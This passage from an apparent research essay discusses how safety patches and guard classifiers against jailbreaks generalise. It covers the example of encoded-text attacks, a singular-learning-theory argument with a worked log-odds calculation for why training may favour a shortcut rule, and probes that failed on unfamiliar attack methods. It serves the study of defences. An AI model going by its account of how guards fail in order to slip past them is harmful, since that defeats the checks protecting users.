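The missing experiment would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could build many patches that stop the recorded attacks equally well, calculate each complexity measure for every patch, and test the patches on hidden families of attacks and on harmless prompts. A useful measure would rank the patches correctly on both tests, across several base models and patching methods. It would also have to predict better than the obvious alternative, which is the patch's success rate on a different hidden family.

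### Equal scores, different rules

One argument for continuing to look for such measures is that tests of behaviour may never be enough. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues argue in *You Are What You Eat* (2025) that two networks can perform equally well on their training data but reach their answers by different methods, and so behave differently in new situations. Standard tests could not then give assurance about a widely used system, because it will meet situations that nobody tested.

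They use singular learning theory to explain how training could favour the wrong solution. Suppose a patch could teach a guard either to block all encoded text or to decode the text and judge what it asks for. The shortcut has a higher loss, by ΔL per example, but is simpler, with a learning coefficient lower by Δλ. In Bayesian learning, ignoring smaller terms, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the shortcut is

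Δλ · ln n − ΔL · n

Suppose ΔL is 0.01 and Δλ is 50. With 10,000 examples the formula gives 460 − 100, which strongly favours the shortcut. With 100,000 it gives 576 − 1,000, which favours the accurate rule. The switch happens at about 55,000 examples. With too few examples, training may therefore produce the shortcut even when the data clearly support the accurate rule.

Developers do not train networks by Bayesian inference, so this is a possible mechanism and not a prediction. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one experiment in which ordinary training behaved similarly. Small networks built like language models first approached a simple solution and later moved to a more complex one. The simple solution generalised, while the complex one had memorised its training data. It is therefore impossible to tell from a low λ alone whether a solution is a harmful shortcut or a sound general rule.

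They consider the objection that trial and error has worked well enough so far, and answer that engineers also improved steam engines by tinkering, until higher pressures caused fatal accidents and made a theory of heat necessary. The analogy is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the theory needed for AI is achievable, and they accept that it may not be.

Their argument is strongest against tests that resemble the training data. Tests with hidden families of attacks can distinguish a guard that blocks all encoded text from one that decodes it, if they also include harmless encoded prompts. No finite set of tests can rule out every other shortcut, so examining a network's internals could provide evidence that more testing would not. But these methods also have to generalise, and the probes that Kirch and colleagues trained mostly failed to generalise to unfamiliar attack methods.
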